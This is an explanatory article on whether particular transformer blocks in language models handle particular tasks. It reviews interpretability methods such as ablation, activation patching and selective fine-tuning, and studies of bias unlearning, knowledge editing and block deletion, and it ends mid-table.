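# Whether particular transformer blocks in language models handle particular tasks

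## What a transformer block is and what would make it a module

Large language models are neural networks that take in text and predict what comes next. Almost all use the transformer design, in which text passes through a series of blocks. The blocks share a layout, but each has its own weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Many papers call a block a layer. Meta's OPT models, for example, have 12 blocks in the version with 125 million weights and 32 in the version with 2.7 billion.

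Different blocks might handle different tasks, so that one does arithmetic, for example, and another handles grammar. Some papers assume this and describe the model as modular, citing Yu and colleagues (2023) and Qin and colleagues (2024). Such a division would be useful in practice, because someone could change how the model does a task by training only the block that handles it.

### Inside a block

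The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector, or list of numbers, for each one. In the smaller OPT model, each vector has 768 numbers. The vector then passes through the blocks in order, and each block changes it. Researchers call this changing vector the residual stream. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) adopts this view of the transformer from Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021).

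Each block has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between tokens. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) uses the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model should complete with "Paris". The starting vector for "in" holds no information about towers, so several attention heads, working in parallel, have to bring it over from the earlier tokens. Each head compares the current token's vector with the vectors of all tokens up to that point and turns the comparisons into weights that sum to one. It then multiplies the vectors by a learned matrix and adds up the results using those weights.

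The second part, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), works on each token's vector separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to each resulting number, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to return to the original width. The numbers between the two multiplications are called neurons.

Write xᵢ for the vector of token i as it enters the block. Leaving aside a rescaling step that comes before each part, the block does this:

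mᵢ = xᵢ + Attention(x₁, …, xᵢ)

yᵢ = mᵢ + MLP(mᵢ)

The next block takes yᵢ as its input. The attention part and the MLP each add their output to the vector rather than replacing it, so the final vector is the original token vector plus everything the attention parts and MLPs added across all the blocks. The model gets its scores for the next token by rescaling this final vector and multiplying it by one last matrix.

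A later block can therefore use, correct or ignore what an earlier block wrote. Whatever block 3 wrote stays in the stream until something cancels it, so block 20 can use it directly. Block 20 can also correct it by adding a vector that points the opposite way. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes components that read an earlier component's signal and boost or cancel it. Finally, block 20 can ignore what block 3 wrote if block 20's matrices give no weight to the direction in which block 3 wrote it.

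The sums also create many paths through the model. Ferrando and colleagues show this with a toy transformer that has two attention layers, each simplified to a single matrix. Multiplying out the equations gives four paths from input to output: one that skips both layers, one through each layer alone, and one through both in turn. Removing a layer leaves two of the four paths. So when a transformer loses a block, the later blocks still receive a stream, though they may not be able to make much use of it.

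This openness counts somewhat against thinking of a block as a self-contained unit. Every part reads from the residual stream, which a formal proposition in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) identifies as the only channel for communication across blocks and token positions. The design doesn't assign tasks to particular blocks, so any specialisation comes from training.

### What would count as a module

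Here, a module is a part of the model that does one job, and damaging or changing it has little effect on other jobs. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, define a module more loosely, as the set of weights responsible for a particular operation. They ask whether a network uses different modules for very different operations and the same module when an operation recurs, and they treat both as matters of degree. The philosopher Jerry Fodor's account of modules in the mind, summarised in *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited*, is much stricter. It requires, among other things, that a module be closed off from information elsewhere in the system. A transformer block seems to fail that requirement, since it reads a stream that every earlier block has written to.

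*Searching for Modularity in Large Language Models*, a 2022 post about the OPT models, proposes a test of modularity that would convince most people. The test removes everything from a model except the parts responsible for writing code, gives it Shakespeare as input, and checks whether it outputs code. The post's own measurements were much simpler and gave no strong evidence for or against modularity.

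*Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* (Béna and Goodman, 2021) tests whether the parts of a divided network take on separate functions. The network had two halves of 100 neurons each. Each half saw its own handwritten digit, and the task required them to exchange only one bit, whether a digit was odd or even. Each half could have kept to its own digit, but on two of the three measures the halves began to specialise only when the network had fewer than 1% of the possible connections between them. This was a tiny recurrent network, so the threshold itself won't carry over to transformers. But if division into parts does so little there, a transformer's division into blocks is weak evidence that the blocks have separate jobs.

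The statement that a block "is responsible for" a task conflates four claims, and people often use evidence for one as evidence for another.

The weakest property is specialisation, which means that a part matters more for some tasks than for others. If removing a block lowers a model's score by 40 points on arithmetic and 25 on translation, the block is specialised for arithmetic, but it is not a module because translation also depends on it.

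A part is separable if removing it harms its own task and leaves the others nearly intact. The block just described does not meet this condition. Something similar happens in real models. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) reports that targeted damage can isolate distinct circuits for different language functions, including grammatical fluency, but also that the resulting patterns of impairment are highly entangled.

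Locatability is the further claim that a measurement can find the part reliably and that different measurements agree. Suppose block 4 detects whether a sentence is a question, and you could remove it without hurting anything else. It writes its result into the stream, where it stays, so a researcher who checks where that information is present will find it after block 4, and also after blocks 5, 6 and 25. Another researcher, who checks which block pushes the output hardest towards an answer, may end up at block 28, which only reads and uses the result. The two researchers would then disagree about where the part is, even though it is separable.

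The last claim, targeted change, is that training only that part changes the behaviour better, or with fewer side effects, than training other parts. Knowing where an error arises is not enough to determine which part to train. Suppose all measurements show that block 4 retrieves which sport an athlete plays, and that it retrieves the wrong one. Retraining block 4 might fix this, but so might retraining block 9, which can overwrite what block 4 wrote. Block 9 may be the safer choice if a dozen other computations depend on block 4.

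### The measuring tools

Probing is the easiest way to look inside a model. A researcher records the stream after some block, for many inputs, and trains a small classifier to predict a property of the input or the output from those vectors. If the classifier succeeds, the vectors contain the information, but the block may not have computed it and the model may not use it. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) say that a successful probe for refusal (a model's declining to answer a harmful request) shows that refusal can be decoded from a layer, but not that the layer computes it. In an extreme case, Béna and Goodman retrained only the final readout of their network to name a digit, and it did very well even if the weights beneath were random, because the digit's image could still be recovered from the network's state. A probe's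 result therefore needs a comparison, for instance with a probe of the same network before training.

Ablation removes or silences a part and measures what the model can no longer do. Researchers can ablate a whole block by skipping it, so that the stream passes by unchanged. For smaller parts, they replace the output with zeros or with its average over many inputs. Ablation is the natural test of whether a part is necessary, meaning that the behaviour fails without it. It does not test whether the part is sufficient, meaning that getting this part right is enough to produce the behaviour. A part can therefore be necessary for a behaviour that is mainly produced elsewhere in the model.

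Ablation can overstate or understate a part's role. Replacing the part's output with zeros may give later blocks inputs they never normally receive, and the resulting errors add to the drop in score. Ablation can also understate the role of an attention head if other heads compensate for its loss. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads that normally contribute little to a task but take over when the usual head is removed, and they cite an estimate that these backups restore about 70% of the lost effect. At that rate, a head that contributed 10 units would appear to contribute 3. A large drop is more informative when compared with the drop from ablating randomly chosen parts of the same size in the same way.

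Activation patching is more precise than silencing a part. The researcher copies the part's internal values from one run of the model into another. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the model first reads "The Louvre is in" and the researcher saves its activations, the values it computes along the way. The model then reads "The Colosseum is in", but the researcher replaces the output of one MLP with its saved output from the first run. If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that MLP carries some information about which landmark is in question. Because the two prompts are otherwise nearly identical, the test excludes parts that deal with English or with places in general. This helps isolate the parts that distinguish the landmarks, but it also means the test misses any part that treats both prompts alike, however essential it is.

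Copying values from an altered prompt into a normal run shows which parts are necessary for the behaviour, while copying values from the normal run into the altered one shows which parts are sufficient to restore it. Neither result implies the other. If the right answer requires both part A and part B, spoiling either one breaks the answer, so both look necessary, but restoring only one doesn't repair it. If either part is enough on its own, spoiling one changes nothing, but restoring one brings the answer back.

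"Sufficient" also needs some care, because a late part's normal output depends on the parts before it, so pasting in that output pastes in their contribution too. Heimersheim and Nanda describe a hypothetical circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", in which an attention head fetches "Nobel" and a later neuron combines it with "Peace". Restoring the neuron's output alone brings back "Prize", although in a normal run the neuron couldn't produce it without the head.

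Gradients can estimate a weight's importance with less computation than ablation. The gradient of the loss (the model's error) with respect to a weight is the rate at which the error changes as that weight changes slightly. One backward pass through the network computes this rate for every weight, whereas ablation would need a separate run for each. Researchers rank weights by the size of the gradient, or by weight times gradient, which estimates how much the error would change if the weight were set to zero. Both scores can mislead because the gradient describes only small changes around the weight's current value. For example, if the error is (w − 1)² for a single weight w, then at w = 1 the error and the gradient are both zero, so both scores rate the weight as unimportant, but setting it to zero would raise the error to 1. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) raise the same objection in *Usable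 XAI* to gradient scores for the words of a prompt.

A related method, attribution patching, uses gradients on activations to approximate the effect of patching. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, chose neurons this way and then ablated them, because the approximation does not itself test what a neuron does. A large gradient on a weight means that a small change there would alter the behaviour, but not necessarily that the weight helps produce the behaviour now.

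Selective fine-tuning is further training in which the researcher updates only chosen parts of the model and freezes the rest. It is the only one of these tools that directly tests targeted change. Success shows that training the chosen block was enough to change the behaviour, but not that the block was responsible for the behaviour beforehand, since it may have learned something new or learned to override the others. To show that the choice of block mattered, the researcher has to train other blocks with the same number of weights, on the same data and with settings chosen just as carefully, then compare both the gains and any unintended changes in behaviour or ability.

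Much of this work uses LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. It leaves a weight matrix W as it is and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product the model adds to it:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8, B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096, which makes 65,536 numbers to train, or about 0.4% as many. LoRA limits the kind of change but not its location, since one can add such matrices to every block or only to a few. If LoRA on three blocks has fewer side effects than ordinary training of the whole model, the reason may be the small, low-rank change rather than the choice of blocks.

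### A worked example

The following numbers are invented. A model with several blocks takes two tests, X and Y, first whole and then with one block missing.

| Model | Score on X | Score on Y |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 90 | 80 |
| Without block 1 | near 0 | near 0 |
| Without block 2 | 40 | 78 |
| Without block 3 | 88 | 35 |

Removing block 2 lowers the score on X by 50 points and on Y by 2, which suggests that the block handles X. But this single dissociation may only mean that X is more fragile, so that any damage harms it first. Block 3 rules that out, since removing it lowers the score on X by 2 points and on Y by 45. Together, the two blocks show a double dissociation, in which damage to one part harms the first task and spares the second, and damage to the other part does the reverse. Neuropsychologists have long applied the same reasoning to patients. Damage to Broca's area impairs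 speech production and damage to Wernicke's area impairs speech comprehension, so the two areas seem to be relatively independent.

Removing block 1 causes the largest drop on X of any block in the table, but performance on Y collapses too. Both tasks need block 1, so it isn't specialised for either, though testing only X would have made it look like the block for X. Block 1 may do early processing that everything later relies on, or the other blocks may not work properly on a stream that lacks its contribution. The results in the table are consistent with both explanations.

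The table supports specialisation for blocks 2 and 3. It also supports their separability, but only as far as two tasks can, since a third task might need both blocks. It provides one kind of measurement of locatability, with nothing to compare it against, and no evidence about targeted change, because nobody has trained anything.

Even a clean double dissociation is weaker evidence for modules than it looks. *Systemic neuropsychology* cites a substantial older literature in which distributed networks with no strongly separable components produce double dissociations when damaged. *Dissociating visuo-spatial and verbal working memory* gives an example from human memory, where a double dissociation had seemed to require separate stores for words and spatial material. A model without these stores fitted the data reasonably well by assuming that the tasks differ mainly in the features that people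 encode.

Csordás and colleagues found another reason for caution about double dissociations. They trained small networks to do two additions, a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for each, and looked for the weights that each addition used. In one type of recurrent network, removing the weights for the first sum cut its accuracy to 2% and left the second at 100%. Removing the weights for the second cut its accuracy to 2% and left the first at 99%. The dissociation was nearly complete, but the network had learned addition twice, once in each set of weights. So a double dissociation may show that two parts are separate without showing that they do different kinds of work.

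Han and colleagues found a pattern among neurons in large language models similar to that of blocks 2 and 3. Across 46 tasks and six models, disabling the neurons most important for one task cut accuracy by an average of 25.9% on other tasks of the same broad kind, such as language or social reasoning, and by 2.5% on tasks of a different kind. But the neurons for all four kinds of task clustered in the same middle and late blocks, so removing one of those blocks entirely could well hurt performance on all four.

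## What Yu et al. (2023) and Qin et al. (2024) found

These two citations could each refer to more than one paper. The most likely pair comes from Heng Ji's research group at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, with Ji and Pengfei Yu as authors on both. Yu, Jeoung and colleagues (2023), in *Unlearning Bias in Language Models by Partitioning Gradients*, tried to remove gender stereotypes from models by retraining only some of their weights. Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?*, studied how editing one fact in a model affects related facts.

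A third paper from the group, *Internal Activation as the Polar Star for Steering Unsafe LLM Behavior* (Han, Qian and colleagues, 2025), cites a Yu et al. (2023) and a Qin et al. (2024) with these two titles. But it cites the first for removing bias and the second for updating a model's knowledge, and neither for the idea that particular blocks handle particular tasks. The identification is therefore plausible but unconfirmed.

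The first citation could also be Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*. This paper is closer to the claim about modularity because it identifies individual attention heads that make a model more likely to give one kind of answer. However, its authors were at Brown University, and none of them worked on the Qin paper.

### Retraining the weights behind a stereotype

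Yu and colleagues propose partitioned contrastive gradient unlearning (PCGU). They applied it to masked language models such as BERT, which are transformers that fill in a blank using the words on both sides of it. They expected bias to spread through large parts of a model, with specific groups of neurons carrying most of it.

The training data are 240 pairs of sentences from the Winogender dataset. In one pair, a professor could not attend a talk because "he" or "she" was preparing for the keynote. Nothing else in the sentence gives the professor's gender, so a preference for "he" must come from what the model has learned about professors, or about pronouns in general.

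PCGU first computes the gradient of the probability that the model assigns to the pronoun in each sentence. This produces two lists, ∇₁ for "he" and ∇₂ for "she", each with one number for every weight in the model (110 million for BERT).

The method then divides the weights into groups much smaller than blocks, each a single row or column of a weight matrix. A row holds the weights applied to one number in the input vector, and a column holds the weights that produce one number in the output vector. Dividing BERT by rows gives about 114,000 groups, and by columns about 88,000. One BERT block alone has about 6,900 rows, with 768 in each of its four attention matrices and 768 and 3,072 in the two matrices of its MLP.

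Next, PCGU ranks the groups by how differently the two gradients point. The score for group i is the cosine similarity of the two pieces of gradient that belong to it:

sᵢ = (∇₁ⁱ · ∇₂ⁱ) / (‖∇₁ⁱ‖ ‖∇₂ⁱ‖)

A row's score is 1 if its two gradients point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Suppose a row has two weights, with gradients (2, 1) for "he" and (4, 2) for "she". Its score is 1, and a small change that makes one pronoun more likely also makes the other more likely, as one would expect of weights that deal with grammar. If another row has gradients (2, 1) and (−2, −1), its score is −1, and any small change that makes "he" more likely makes "she" less likely. PCGU ranks the rows from lowest score to highest.

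The score ignores the size of the gradients. Yu and colleagues say this size depends heavily on unrelated values. A row with gradients (0.002, 0.001) and (−0.002, −0.001) therefore ranks as high as the row with (2, 1) and (−2, −1), although the first row has a thousandth of the influence on the pronoun.

Finally, PCGU freezes everything except the k groups at the top of the ranking and takes a training step on those. The step lowers the probability of the "advantaged" pronoun, the one that news text more often pairs with the occupation. For surgeons this is "he", with about 96% of cases. If a marks the advantaged pronoun and α is the size of the step, each selected group changes as follows:

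θᵢ ← θᵢ − α∇ₐⁱ

Yu and colleagues tried values of k near a tenth of the available groups. With rows as the groups, the best results came from a k of 3,000 in one version of BERT and 14,000 in another. They redid the ranking for every batch of 64 sentence pairs, so PCGU can train different rows at each step and does not identify a fixed set of rows where the bias is located. The paper does not report which blocks the selected rows belong to.

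### What happened to the bias scores

Yu and colleagues tested cased BERT, which distinguishes capital letters, uncased BERT, which does not, RoBERTa (125 million weights) and ALBERT (11 million weights). Their main benchmark, StereoSet, has sentences in three versions: a stereotype, its opposite and nonsense. In one set, the sentences describe girls as more "soft", "determined" or "fish" than boys.

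The stereotype score is the share of cases in which the model prefers the stereotype to its opposite, so 0.5 means no overall preference. The language score is the share of comparisons in which it prefers a meaningful version to the nonsensical one. A perfect model would score 1 on the language score, and guessing would give 0.5.

| Model | Weights trained | Stereotype score | Language score |
|---|---|---|---|
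| BERT, cased | None | 0.569 | 0.873 |
| | 3,000 rows | 0.534 | 0.837 |
| | All | 0.513 | 0.596 |
| BERT, uncased | None | 0.514 | 0.772 |
| | 14,000 rows | 0.496 | 0.768 |
| | All | 0.485 | 0.651 |
| RoBERTa | None | 0.625 | 0.917 |
| | 22,000 rows | 0.570 | 0.839 |
| | All | 0.542 | 0.683 |
| ALBERT | None | 0.500 | 0.567 |
| | 1,000 rows | 0.481 | 0.537 |
| | All | 0.484 | 0.445 |

In cased BERT, training 3,000 rows removed about half of the preference for stereotypes and reduced the model's language ability only slightly. Training all the weights removed more of the preference but lowered the language score to 0.596, not far above guessing. The pattern was the same in RoBERTa. Yu and colleagues conclude that some form of partitioning is clearly necessary and that not all weights contribute equally to bias.

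The first conclusion is reasonable for this training procedure, which badly damages the model when nothing limits the training. The second needs a different comparison, because training 3,000 rows instead of all 114,000 might do less damage whichever rows are chosen. A matched control would train 3,000 randomly chosen rows on the same data for the same number of steps.

In their discussion of limitations, Yu and colleagues say that training individual weights chosen at random had an effect similar to training all the weights. This is some evidence that PCGU's choice of rows matters. But they give no scores for these runs, and choosing single weights at random differs from choosing a few thousand whole rows. They also say that they did not study the choice of partition extensively.

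Changing the training signal made a large difference. The main experiments used news statistics to decide which pronoun to make less likely. A variant used the model's own predictions instead, and its training step also made the other pronoun more likely. PCGU's ranking doesn't depend on which pronoun counts as advantaged, so both versions chose rows by the same rule. The variant's stereotype scores, 0.578 for cased BERT and 0.621 for RoBERTa, stayed close to those of the untrained models. So even if the ranking finds the rows that matter for gender bias, training those rows is not enough to reduce it.

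ALBERT is the exception in the table, since PCGU made it slightly worse on both scores. Its stereotype score was already perfect, so it could not improve. Yu and colleagues suggest that PCGU may work better in larger models, where knowledge is more distributed, or that their rule for stopping training was imprecise. ALBERT is also a poor test of claims about particular blocks. It is small because all its blocks share one set of weights, so retraining one block changes the others too.

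The gains on StereoSet carried over only weakly to a second benchmark, CrowS-Pairs, where cased BERT went from 0.551 to 0.548 and RoBERTa from 0.593 to 0.584 (0.5 is again ideal). Yu and colleagues think this is because PCGU's gradients are more similar to the probabilities used in StereoSet than to those used in CrowS-Pairs. If so, part of the improvement is specific to one way of measuring bias. The StereoSet results were also unstable, in that a model's score on one half of the benchmark was a poor guide to its score on the other.

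### Whether gender bias has weights of its own

If the selected rows formed a module for gender bias, training them would leave other behaviour nearly intact. The language scores give some support to this, at least for BERT. Yu and colleagues also looked at a few individual prompts, including "The professor had to write [MASK] keynote", where a model can avoid gender by filling the blank with "a" or "the". These two words had 88% of the probability before PCGU and 86% after it, while "his" and "her" together rose from 7% to 10%.

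They also tested two prompts phrased as statements of fact, such as "Men run [MASK] than women do". The model gave "faster" a probability of about 90% both before and after training, with changes of less than one percentage point. Yu and colleagues write that facts and biases may therefore be in separate parts of the model. A simpler explanation is that the training sentences concerned only pronouns, while the missing word here is an adverb. These two prompts don't show which explanation is correct.

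The results also suggest that different kinds of bias share weights. PCGU training used only gender and occupation, but it also changed stereotype scores for race and religion. Depending on the run, cased BERT's scores after training ranged from 0.44 to 0.54 for race and from 0.38 to 0.75 for religion, while RoBERTa's ranged from 0.41 to 0.65 for race and from 0.35 to 0.75 for religion. These ranges all include the ideal score of 0.5, which Yu and colleagues take as a sign that the selected weights relate to bias in general.

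That would be an argument against separability, because a change aimed at one bias altered the others. It is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that the findings support the idea that different types of bias arise in different areas of the model. Both readings are uncertain because the ranges are wide, the paper does not give the scores for race and religion before training, and StereoSet has only 237 usable examples about religion. Yu and colleagues say the differences may be noise.

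All four models fill in blanks, whereas the current debate about modularity is mostly about decoder models, which predict the next word. Yu and colleagues say that the basic form of PCGU does not apply directly to models that generate text, because sentence pairs that differ in a single word are hard to obtain and use with them. They suggest adapting the method to these models as a possible extension.

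### Facts that change together

Qin and colleagues studied knowledge editing, which changes a fact that a model has learned without retraining it from scratch. In their running example, an edit changes Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship from the United States to Syria. The edited model should then also answer that he speaks Arabic, a consequence that researchers call a ripple effect. Editing methods usually get the edited fact right more than 90% of the time, but they struggle to get half of the ripple effects right, even on the simplest task in the RippleEdits benchmark.

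Qin and colleagues hypothesised that an edit spreads to a related fact when the model stores the two facts in similar weights. They represented the storage of a fact by the gradient of the probability of the correct answer. Let g₁ be this gradient for the fact that someone edits, and g₂ the gradient for the related fact. GradSim is their cosine similarity:

GradSim = (g₁ · g₂) / (‖g₁‖ ‖g₂‖)

This number should predict ripple effects because, if an edit moves the weights a small distance ε in the direction of g₁, the probability of the second answer changes by about ε(g₁ · g₂). When two facts have similar gradients, the probabilities of their answers therefore tend to rise and fall together. This holds wherever the shared weights are, so the prediction doesn't require each fact to be stored in a particular part of the model.

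The edits in the experiments were less simple than that. Qin and colleagues edited GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-2 7B with ROME and MEMIT, which select particular weights and rewrite them. An edit also pushes the model towards a new answer (Syria), whereas GradSim uses the gradients of the original answers (the United States and English). So it was unclear how well GradSim would work.

Qin et al. measured ripple effects in three ways. They counted how many of 50 sampled answers to each question contained the correct one, measured how much the edit raised the log-probability of the correct answer, and divided that rise by the rise for the edited fact. GradSim correlated positively with success across the models, editing methods and measures. The highest correlation was 0.85, which accounts for about 72% of the variation (0.85²).

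The data points fall into two clusters, which Qin and colleagues attribute to successful and unsuccessful edits. This makes the correlation harder to interpret, because two well-separated clusters can produce a high correlation even if GradSim predicts little within either cluster.

RippleEdits also includes facts that should stay the same after an edit. For these facts, Qin and colleagues found no significant correlation, which they take as confirmation that GradSim is specific to real ripple effects. But this result is slightly puzzling for the storage hypothesis. If two facts share weights, editing one should disturb the other whether or not the change follows logically, so one might expect more damage to the facts with the highest GradSim, even among those that should stay the same.

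### Three ways for a ripple to go wrong

In the study's most interesting cases, the model's answers change together even though the facts logically require something else. After the edit about DiCaprio's citizenship, both GPT-2 and LLaMA complete "Leonardo DiCaprio is not a citizen of" with "Syria", despite the negation. Across many such pairs, the gain in probability for the original statement and the gain for the negated one lie almost on a straight line, and GradSim between the two statements is very high.

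Qin and colleagues describe "over-ripple errors", in which a model edited to give a new answer to one question also gives that answer to questions that need a different one. For example, it may say "Syria" when asked which language DiCaprio speaks. They computed GradSim for "Syria" and "Arabic" as answers to the language question, and the similarity to the edited fact was much higher for "Syria".

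The third failure was in carrying edits from one language to another. Qin and colleagues used Baichuan, a model trained on Chinese and English. They edited facts in one language and asked about them in the other. Performance was low, and GradSim was mostly close to zero.

According to the paper's abstract, these failures often go with very low GradSim. This fits the multilingual case, and it fits over-ripple errors if one looks at the correct answer. It doesn't fit negation, for which the paper reports very high values. A better summary is that two answers with high GradSim tend to change together, which helps when both should change and causes errors when only one should.

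### What a single similarity score hides

GradSim covers all the model's weights at once, so it can't show which blocks two facts have in common. Take an invented model with two blocks of two weights each, and mark the boundary between the blocks with a vertical line. The gradients for two facts are:

g₁ = (3, 0 | 0, 4)

g₂ = (3, 0 | 4, 0)

Each gradient has length 5. Their dot product is 3 × 3 = 9 in the first block and 0 in the second, so GradSim is 9/(5 × 5) = 0.36. All of the similarity comes from the first block, where the cosine similarity is 1. In the second block it is 0.

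Swapping the two blocks gives the gradients (0, 4 | 3, 0) and (4, 0 | 3, 0). GradSim is again 0.36, but all of it now comes from the second block. Someone who wanted to change both facts together would need to train different blocks in the two models, but couldn't tell this from the score.

Qin et al. (2024) examined individual blocks only in an appendix. They phrased one fact, about the currency of DiCaprio's new country, in three ways. For each phrasing, they calculated the total size of the gradient in the second MLP matrix of each of the 32 blocks of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. The three profiles were very similar, so they suggest that specific parameters may encode a piece of knowledge.

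The appendix does not include an unrelated fact for comparison. The same blocks might have large gradients for almost any sentence because of how the model was built or trained, in which case the matching profiles would have nothing to do with DiCaprio. Even a profile unique to this fact would show only the total gradient in each block, and two facts can have equal totals in a block while depending on completely different weights inside it.

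Qin et al. acknowledge that they found a correlation and did not establish a cause. They also did not use GradSim to improve an edit. A direct test would choose which weights to edit by the overlap between two facts, then check whether ripple effects improve compared with edits of the same size elsewhere.

### Attention heads that favour memory or context

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick intervened on particular parts of a model. They studied what happens when a prompt contradicts something the model learned in training. For example, a prompt states that the capital of Poland is London, then asks for the capital of Poland. The model can answer "Warsaw" from memory or "London" from the prompt. They made 62,992 such prompts by pairing 248 countries and territories with one another's capitals.

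Yu et al. ran these prompts on GPT-2 models and on Pythia, a family of models with public training data. Models were more likely to answer from memory when the country appeared often in the training data. They were less likely to answer with the city in the prompt when that city, such as Beijing, also appeared there often. Larger models answered from memory more often overall, up to the largest tested, which had 2.8 billion weights.

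Each attention head adds its output to the residual stream, and Yu, Merullo and Pavlick used this to find the heads involved. They multiplied a head's output by the model's final matrix, which shows how much the head directly raises the score of each possible next token. Subtracting the head's contribution to "Warsaw" from its contribution to "London" shows which answer the head raises more. A head that affects the answer only by passing information to later heads would not stand out on this measure.

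They applied this to the 384 heads of Pythia-1.4b, using 100 prompts that the model had answered from memory and 100 that it had answered from the prompt. Several heads consistently favoured one kind of answer. They chose the two of these that changed the most answers when scaled: head 7 in layer 15, which favours the memorised city, and head 14 in layer 19, which favours the city in the prompt.

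Scaling here means multiplying the vectors that a head passes between tokens by a factor α. Setting α to 1 changes nothing, setting it to 0 removes the head's contribution, and a negative value reverses that contribution. For the memory head, the best setting was −0.7. Across the full set of prompts, this made the model give the city in the prompt 88% of the time and the memorised city 4% of the time. The model still named one of the two cities in about 92% of cases, so reversing the head's contribution did not simply break the model's ability to answer.

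This is a large effect for one head, but the negative setting reverses the head, so that it pushes against the memorised answer. That is a stronger intervention than removing the head's normal support for the answer. The 88% therefore shows how well the head can steer the answer, but it probably overstates how much the model normally relies on that head to recall capitals.

Making the model answer from memory was harder than making it follow the prompt, and the head that favours the prompt was less effective at changing answers than the memory head. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick also report that the mechanism does not necessarily generalise well beyond this task, that the memory head may have other functions, and that it may not be the only head that favours memory.

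### How much of this concerns blocks

None of the three studies tests a whole block. Their evidence on the four claims is given below, with each claim applied to the parts that the study examined.

| | PCGU | GradSim | Scaling heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part examined | Rows or columns of weight matrices | All weights together | Single attention heads |
| Specialisation | Assumed by the ranking | Not tested | Supported for one task |
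| Separability | Mixed evidence | Not tested | Limited evidence |
| Locatability | Not tested | Not tested | Two measures, chosen to agree |
| Targeted change | Tested without a matched control | Not tested | Not tested by training |

One measurement found attention heads that favour a particular answer, and scaling those heads then changed the answers. Locatability requires this kind of agreement between the two results. But the researchers kept the heads for which scaling worked best, so some of the agreement comes from the selection.

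The results for a head also don't transfer to the block that contains it. Each block in Pythia-1.4b has 16 heads and an MLP. The memory head could be highly specialised while the other 15 heads do unrelated work, and training or removing the whole block would then affect much more than the recall of capitals. PCGU's results don't transfer to blocks either, because the rows it selects might come from every block in the model.

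Both Illinois methods could provide evidence about blocks with fairly little extra work. For PCGU, one could count the selected rows in each block and check whether they cluster in certain blocks more than expected by chance. For GradSim, one could split the dot product by block, as in the example above, and test whether the overlap in a few blocks predicts ripple effects as well as the total does. To show more than a correlation in either case, someone would have to train the chosen blocks and compare the results with those from training other blocks.

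*TRACE* (2026), which proposes a method for training a model on several tasks in turn, makes a similar claim about modularity but cites other work. It describes transformers as having significant modular specialisation, citing findings that some heads and neurons are active only in certain tasks, that researchers can often remove over 80% of a model's neurons with little loss of performance, and that a few "cornerstone" layers account for most of the reduction in error. Its method finds the weights that matter for each task and trains only those.

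Only the first of these findings concerns differences between tasks. If a model still performs well without most of its neurons, many of them are redundant for the tasks tested, but the remaining ones may serve every task. A cornerstone layer might also be one that all tasks need, like block 1 in the earlier invented example, whose removal ruined performance on both tests.

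## What happens when whole blocks are removed, swapped or probed

None of the studies so far tested whole blocks, which are what the claim is about. The most direct test is to delete a trained model's blocks one at a time. Deleting most blocks does surprisingly little damage, whereas if each block handled its own task, every deletion should ruin performance on some task.

### Deleting and swapping single blocks

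In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) removed each block in turn from eight models, four from the GPT-2 family (12 to 48 blocks) and four from Pythia (24 or 32). They ran the altered models on a million tokens of varied text and compared the predictions with those of the intact models. In a second experiment they swapped two neighbouring blocks, so that block 7, say, ran before block 6. Without retraining, the altered models kept 72–95% of their original accuracy in predicting the next token.

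That range can't include the first block, because deleting or swapping it was catastrophic in all eight models, which then spread their probability thinly over many tokens. Swapping the last two blocks did similar damage in some models, though the GPT-2 models largely kept their predictions. The pattern was much the same on three benchmarks: HellaSwag (picking the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene), ARC-Easy (school science questions) and LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage).

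*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports an even starker contrast, in which only the first block was crucial and deleting any other barely raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. In 2016, Veit and colleagues had found the same robustness in image-recognition networks that, like transformers, add each layer's output to a running sum. Networks without such sums failed when a layer was removed. The robustness therefore probably has more to do with this running sum (the residual stream) than with language.

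Swapping two neighbours did less harm than deleting one of them, and a little algebra suggests why. Write f and g for what the two blocks add to the stream. In the normal order, the stream leaves the pair as

x + f(x) + g(x + f(x))

and in the swapped order as

x + g(x) + f(x + g(x))

If f(x) is small compared with x, or lies in directions that don't affect g, then g(x + f(x)) is close to g(x). If g(x) has as little effect on f, both orders give roughly x + f(x) + g(x). So a harmless swap means that the neighbouring blocks hardly depend on each other's output, not that they do the same thing. One could handle dates and the other pronouns, and the order still wouldn't matter.

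Deleting blocks is a better test of specialisation, but scores on general text can fail to reveal it. If a block is essential for one kind of task, and that task accounts for 2% of the tokens in the test, deleting the block could destroy the ability and lower overall accuracy by only two percentage points. Researchers have to score several tasks separately to find such a block.

### Rearranging the middle of a model

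Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) did this in *Transformer Layers as Painters* with five benchmarks: HellaSwag, LAMBADA, ARC, GSM8K (school maths word problems) and WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to). Their main model was Llama-2 7B, which has 32 blocks. Again without retraining, they changed how the model ran its middle blocks and left the first and last few alone.

| Change to the middle blocks of Llama-2 7B | Harm to the typical benchmark score |
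|---|---|
| Each becomes a copy of the centre block | Most |
| The model skips them | ↓ |
| All run side by side on the same input, and the model averages the results | ↓ |
| They run in reverse order | ↓ |
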